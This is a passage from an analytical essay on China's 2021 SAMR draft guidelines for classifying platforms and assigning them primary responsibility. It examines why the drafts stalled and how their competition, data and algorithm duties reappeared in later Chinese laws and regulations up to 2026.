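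Hou and Han are right about the competition duties. Articles 5 to 7 of the Act contain 22 obligations, if each numbered duty in Articles 5 and 6 counts as one and Article 7 as another. SAMR's drafts had nothing as specific as the EU's rules letting merchants offer lower prices elsewhere, or requiring gatekeepers to show advertisers what they paid for each advertisement. But Hou and Han count only four duties in the drafts because they leave out governance, risk and audits, which a company would have had to staff and pay for. Their criticism that the drafts were vague is the hardest to answer, because SAMR could have used the Commission's more detailed wording and mostly didn't.

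### The case for covering more platforms

The best argument for SAMR's wider scheme is that market power isn't the only reason to regulate a platform. Hou later moved some way towards this view. In *平台形态演变视域下垄断行为的异化与因应* (侯利阳, 2024), he argues that antitrust law can deal with disputes between platforms but works badly against a platform that organises a market and uses that power to make more money in it. He proposes different supervision for different types of platform, official guidance and oversight for the internal rules of large ones, and a ban on self-preferencing for super platforms. His proposal keeps SAMR's idea of types and grades but reserves one of the heaviest duties for the top grade.

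Sorting platforms by type could also make interoperability safer. Chen Bing and Zhang Haodong of Nankai University warn in *常态化监管下平台互联互通的实施路向* (2023) that opening up platforms can endanger data, create new restrictions on competition and worsen the imbalance between strong and weak platforms. They want classification and grading to help set the limits of the duty to interoperate. That makes sense, because opening a payment service to rivals carries different risks from opening a video site. Setting limits this way would also have given SAMR's six platform types more of a purpose.

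Zhang Chenying of Tsinghua University makes a more demanding argument in *公共性视角下的互联网平台反垄断规制* (2021). Zhang thinks platforms have taken on a public character because they allocate resources and make rules for whole markets, and that qualifying platforms should have special duties towards competition. By this reasoning, a payment service or a food delivery platform could qualify as easily as a search engine.

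Chen Hongmin and two co-authors take nearly the opposite position in *中国互联网平台的反垄断监管* (2024), arguing that regulators should be lenient about a platform's size and strict about its conduct. This would avoid penalising companies merely for growing, but it is difficult to apply to self-preferencing. A small grocery app that lists its own vegetables first does little harm when shoppers can easily go elsewhere, so a strict rule against self-preferencing would still need some test of size or power to exempt it.

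## What became of the drafts?

SAMR does not appear to have finished either draft. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation, still listed the classification draft as "processing consultation" in June 2026, more than four and a half years after comments closed. It listed the responsibility draft the same way in May. News coverage up to early December 2026 includes no report of either draft being finalized, withdrawn or replaced.

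Trackers can fall out of date, so SAMR's own plans are better evidence. On 20 September 2026 Zhu Jianqiao, who heads SAMR's online trading department, described its work on platforms for the five years to 2030. *市场监管总局三措并举助力平台经济健康创新发展* (China National Radio, 2026) reported plans to amend the E-Commerce Law, draw up a "negative list" for platforms' rules and write a guide for evaluating their compliance, but no plan to finish the 2021 drafts.

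On 2 December Wang Shizhong, another SAMR department head, promised new and revised antitrust guides and standards for platforms, according to China News Service's *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026). SAMR could therefore still return to the drafts. But Wang picked out three topics for study that are not among the four competition duties of 2021: collusion through algorithms, demands for the lowest price online, and "killer acquisitions", in which a big company buys a young rival to get rid of it.

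### Why did they stall?

SAMR seems never to have explained the delay, so every explanation is an inference, mostly from timing.

The political mood changed within months. In March 2022 a State Council committee led by Liu He, then a vice-premier, told regulators to finish their "rectification" of the large platforms as soon as possible. In April the Politburo promised measures to support platform companies and "normalised" supervision (常态化监管), meaning routine enforcement instead of a campaign. Imposing new duties on the biggest companies would have sent investors the opposite message.

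That policy has lasted. In *坚持监管规范和促进发展并重* (2025), 解石坡 and two colleagues at the law firm Han Kun find that party and government statements from 2024 also paired innovation with normalised supervision. They list the 2025 priorities of SAMR's head, Luo Wen: platform rules, fees, live-stream shopping and algorithms. SAMR could pursue all four without sorting platforms by size. In June 2026, seven departments published a plan to help large, medium and small platform companies develop together (Xinhua, *China unveils action plan on coordinated development of platform enterprises*, 2026).

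But two later measures count against the political explanation that China's leaders simply turned against special rules for big platforms. In June 2022, two months after the Politburo's statement, SAMR proposed binding rules that contained two of the responsibility draft's competition duties. In 2024, the State Council gave large platforms extra duties over data.

The planned amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law explains those facts better. The legislature took it up on 19 October 2021, ten days before SAMR published the drafts. With a stronger statute on the way, SAMR had less reason to finish guidelines that could not support a fine. It could instead write the competition duties into binding rules under the new law, which it tried to do in June 2022.

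This does not explain what happened to the duties on governance, risk and audits. The CAC may have been the obstacle to those. On 14 November 2021, six days after SAMR's consultation closed, the CAC published draft regulations on network data with its own definition of a large platform and a yearly audit by an outside firm. If both regulators had gone ahead, a company could have faced two definitions and two sets of audits. However, there is no public evidence that SAMR gave way to the CAC.

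The grading test also needed a lot of revision, and companies may have pointed this out in their comments, which SAMR has not published. Probably the amended law made the guidelines less useful, and by the time it took effect there was little political support for heavier duties.

### What happened to the competition duties?

Regulators have since covered much of the same ground in other rules, most of them binding.

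| Rule | Status | Binding? | Treatment of size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions, led by the CAC | In force March 2022 | Yes | User numbers are one factor in grading, without a threshold |
| Amended Anti-Monopoly Law | In force August 2022 | Yes | No grades |
| SAMR's rules on abuse of dominance | In force April 2023 | Yes | No grades; only dominant companies covered |
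| SAMR's rules on online unfair competition | In force September 2024 | Yes | No grades |
| State Council's network data regulations | In force January 2025 | Yes | Extra duties for large platforms |
| Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law | In force October 2025 | Yes | No grades for platforms |
| SAMR and CAC measures on platform rules | In force February 2026 | Yes | Trading platforms of every size covered |
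| SAMR's antitrust compliance guidelines | Adopted February 2026 | No | No grades |
| CAC-led rules on personal data at large platforms | Draft, November 2025 | Would be | Only large platforms covered |
| E-Commerce Law amendment | Draft, July 2026 | Would be | Duties vary with the service provided |

The 2022 amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law changed less for platforms than its publicity suggested. The legislature added that companies must not use data, algorithms, technology, capital or platform rules to do what the law already forbade. The addition created no new offences and did not remove the need to prove dominance. Slaughter and May's *中国反垄断法发展动态* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that SAMR has issued rules and guidelines to fill in the amended law, but that parts of it remain open to interpretation.

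The ban on self-preferencing came closest to binding law in SAMR's June 2022 draft on abuse of dominance. That draft would have barred dominant platforms that compete with their business users from displaying or ranking their own goods first without justification. It would also have barred them from using the merchants' non-public data to develop their own goods or make decisions. SAMR had proposed both duties eight months earlier in the responsibility draft, which is therefore a likely source, although SAMR did not cite it. The 2022 version was narrower because it applied only to dominant platforms and allowed them to justify ranking their own goods first.

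SAMR deleted the whole article proposing a ban on self-preferencing from the final rules, which it issued in March 2023. It can still pursue self-preferencing under the Anti-Monopoly Law's clause on "other" abuses, but only case by case.

A similar but weaker provision appears in the 2024 rules on online unfair competition. Platforms with a "competitive advantage" may not, without justification, abuse their transaction data or control of traffic to disrupt other companies' online services. One example SAMR gave was improperly interfering with the order in which goods appear. The earlier hypothetical marketplace, which adds 10 points to its own kettle's search score, might break this rule even if it is not dominant. But SAMR would have to show that the bonus was improper and that it disrupted another company's service, whereas under the responsibility draft the bonus alone would have been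 enough.

These rules grew out of SAMR's August 2021 draft on unfair online competition, which came out two months before the responsibility draft. Their overlap with the responsibility draft is therefore weak evidence that it had any later influence.

The legislature also amended the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, effective 15 October 2025 (SAMR's notice on carrying out the law, 2026). Platforms may no longer force merchants to sell below cost under the platform's pricing rules. The ban also covers small platforms, which makes sense because a merchant who depends on a local delivery app can be as vulnerable as one who depends on Meituan.

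#### The 2026 compliance guidelines

In November 2025, SAMR opened a two-week consultation on new draft guidelines for antitrust compliance by platforms. It adopted the final version on 13 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation drafted guidelines on anti-monopoly compliance*. Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover eight high-risk practices, including forced exclusivity and sales below cost.

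SAMR's *互联网平台反垄断合规指引* (2026) has no article on self-preferencing and none barring platforms from using merchants' data to compete with them. Its provision on discrimination concerns merchants and consumers in the same position, so a marketplace that favors its own products could argue that the provision doesn't apply, because those products are neither merchants nor consumers.

The provisions on interoperability and tying fared better, but they survive only as examples of conduct that the law already forbids to dominant companies. SAMR's example of a refusal to deal is a dominant platform that blocks links or technical access without justification. A platform can cite data security in its defense, but SAMR generally rejects the argument that blocking protects the integrity of the platform's "ecosystem". It also warns dominant platforms against unreasonable limits on payment methods. Both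 passages could count against a dominant marketplace that excluded every rival payment service from its checkout.

In Article 21, "classification and grading" (分类分级) refers to antitrust risks, not platforms. SAMR encourages each platform to sort its own risks by type and grade. It also suggests that companies check their pricing, recommendation and ranking algorithms for discriminatory design, and keep audit records when they correct an algorithm. Such a check would probably find the 10-point bonus, but the company could ignore the finding because Article 37 makes the guidelines non-mandatory.

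Li (2026), in *China clarifies antitrust expectations for tech platforms in new guidelines*, reports that the final text broadened the definition of a platform and extended obligations to merchants. The text is non-binding, so "obligations" may be too strong a word. Merchants must cooperate with antitrust investigations, but that duty comes from the Anti-Monopoly Law.

There is good evidence that these guidelines came from the antitrust guidelines of February 2021. SAMR copied the antitrust guidelines' definition of a platform almost word for word and referred readers to them by name. It did not copy the definition in the October drafts or refer readers to those drafts.

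SAMR has relied less on dominance cases against platforms than one might expect from the number of rules. Slaughter and May's *蛇年回顾* (2026), a review of the previous year's enforcement, found that domestic dominance cases still centred on utilities and medicines. For platforms, SAMR combined unfair-competition law with "soft" measures. It plans more of these. In September 2026 Wang Guowei, SAMR's head of planning, said it would use compliance guides, administrative guidance and warnings earlier to prevent monopolistic conduct, according to People's Daily's *推动平台经济创新和健康发展* (2026). The 2021 drafts had a similar preventive aim, but they would have specified each company's duties.

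### Primary responsibility without grades

SAMR has continued to use the idea of primary responsibility. It has mostly based that responsibility on what a platform does, and secondarily on the platform's size.

The clearest example is *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), a set of measures on platform rules that SAMR and the CAC brought into force on 1 February 2026. The measures require trading platforms to make, change and apply their rules openly and fairly. They define a trading platform by its function, so a live-streaming service counts as one if it lets merchants show products, generate orders or take payment. They apply to a new service with 100,000 users as well as to Taobao.

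In 2023 Beijing's market regulator (北京市市场监督管理局) issued a guide, *网络交易经营者落实主体责任指引（市场监管领域）2023版*, whose title is close to that of the responsibility draft. It set out general duties for online traders and for platforms, then covered antitrust, fair competition, consumer rights, prices and advertising. The similar title is weak evidence that the guide was based on the draft, because "carrying out primary responsibility" is a stock phrase in Chinese regulation.

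Beijing has also proposed guidance on platforms' service agreements and trading rules, under which a platform would set up a compliance unit suited to its size and level of risk. The proposal doesn't set a number of users at which a platform would need a bigger unit. In late 2021, Shanghai's market regulator issued a narrower trial guide on the use of algorithms in online marketing.

The tone has changed since 2021, most clearly in a national-style draft opinion on trading platforms' compliance, *关于推动网络交易平台企业落实合规管理主体责任的指导意见*, written after the party congress of October 2022. Companies would choose a compliance system that suits their business and decide how many compliance staff to hire based on their structure, scale and headcount. One stated aim is to lower the cost of compliance. Companies would still have primary responsibility, but with much more say in what it involves.

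#### The E-Commerce Law amendment

On 4 July 2026, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the E-Commerce Law that would back platforms' primary responsibility with much stronger penalties. The current law caps fines at 2 million yuan. For the gravest violations, the draft would allow fines of up to 5% of a platform's turnover the previous year, as 王文博 (2026) reported in *电子商务法迎修改 明确平台经济各方权利义务*. A platform with a turnover of 100 billion yuan could be fined up to 5 billion, which is 2,500 times the current limit. Regulators could also stop a platform from registering new users or suspend part of its business.

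Setting fines as a percentage makes them grow with the company, so grades are not needed. This avoids the 2021 test's dependence on share prices, but it does not give the largest platforms any extra duties.

谢尧雯 (2026) explains in *回应平台经济新发展 完善数字市场治理规则* that the draft adds "order generation" to the services that can make a company an e-commerce platform, and matches a platform's duties to the services it provides. A video app that only takes orders would not automatically have all the duties of a full marketplace. This uses platform types better than SAMR did in 2021. 谢尧雯 argues that responsibility should depend on which steps of a sale the platform controls, what information it holds and which risks it can prevent.

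In an official interview about the amendment, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce promised to improve "tiered and graded supervision" (分层分级监管), according to Xinhua's *两部门就电子商务法修正草案征求意见稿答记者问* (2026). The phrase could mean a return to the classification draft, but it could equally refer to dividing work among national and local regulators. The officials used it while discussing coordination between different bodies, and they gave no thresholds.

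Zhu promised in September to make platforms bear their "gatekeeper" (守门人) responsibility, meaning their duty to check merchants and comply with the law. This is much closer to primary responsibility than to the EU's sense of "gatekeeper".

The amendment was still a proposal in the autumn. Comments were due by 4 August, and China had given no timetable for adoption, according to *China's proposed amendments to its 2019 E-Commerce Law* (2026), a summary by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT).

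SAMR has meanwhile written rules for single industries. In June 2026 it proposed ten rules on food delivery subsidies, including a ban on forcing merchants to join promotions, according to *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (Yin, 2026). Food delivery was only one of 31 sub-types in the classification draft. A rule for one industry can address that industry's problems, such as a subsidy war, but SAMR has to write another rule when the same conduct appears in ride-hailing.

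### Where the grades and algorithm duties went

Many of the responsibility draft's algorithm duties soon had binding equivalents. On 31 December 2021, the CAC, SAMR and two other bodies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions are much clearer than SAMR's call for "transparent" recommendations. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is recommending things to them, publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings in a suitable form, and let users switch off personalised recommendations.

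The provisions also forbid companies from using algorithms to charge consumers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Delivery platforms and others that direct workers must improve how their software sets pay and hours and assigns orders. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Fines are generally 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is small for a company the size of Meituan.

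SAMR signed the provisions on recommendation algorithms, but they did not come from its October drafts, because the CAC had already published a draft of them in August. The provisions do tell regulators to grade recommendation services by factors such as influence on public opinion, type of content, number of users and sensitivity of data, but they set no thresholds and do not include market value as a factor.

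Numerical thresholds returned in the State Council's network data regulations, which have been in force since 1 January 2025 and use them to define a "large network platform" (大型网络平台). A CAC-led draft of November 2025 builds on that definition.

| | SAMR's large grade, October 2021 draft | CAC network data draft, November 2021 | Network data regulations, 2024 | CAC-led personal data draft, November 2025 |
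| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 50 million active a year in China | More than 50 million | 50 million registered, or 10 million active a month | 50 million registered, or 10 million active a month |
| Business | A prominent main business | No separate test | Complex types of business | Important services, or several types of business |
| Market value | 100 billion yuan | None | None | None |
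| Power or impact | Relatively strong power to restrict merchants | Much personal and important data, ability to mobilise society, and market dominance | Data handling has a major effect on national security, the economy or people's livelihoods | Loss or leak of data would have a major effect on the same interests |

The 50 million figure in the State Council's 2024 regulations can be traced to the CAC's draft of November 2021, which became those regulations. The CAC may have borrowed the figure from SAMR's draft, published 16 days earlier, but it cited no source, and 50 million is a round number that it could have chosen independently.

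The measures also differ. Registered accounts accumulate, so a fading social network might have 50 million of them but far fewer people who still open the app. The alternative monthly threshold covers smaller but busy services. The 400-million-user service described earlier would no longer be excluded by its valuation, because there is no test of market value. It would still have to meet the tests of complexity and impact, which are as hard to measure as restrictive ability.

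Large platforms must publish a yearly report on how they protect personal data. The regulations also bar them from using data, algorithms or platform rules to mislead users about data handling, deny users access to their own data without justification, or discriminate unreasonably between users. If "users" includes merchants, a merchant could demand access to its sales records, a right the responsibility draft apparently did not offer. The CAC's 2021 draft would have made messaging services open data interfaces to one another, but the State Council left this out of the final regulations, so interoperability was dropped from the data rules too.

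The November 2025 draft, which the CAC wrote with the Ministry of Public Security, would go further on procedure. The authorities would publish a list of the platforms covered, as they would under the CAC's September proposal on supervisory bodies. However, the duties would concern personal data and would not stop a listed company from favoring its own products.
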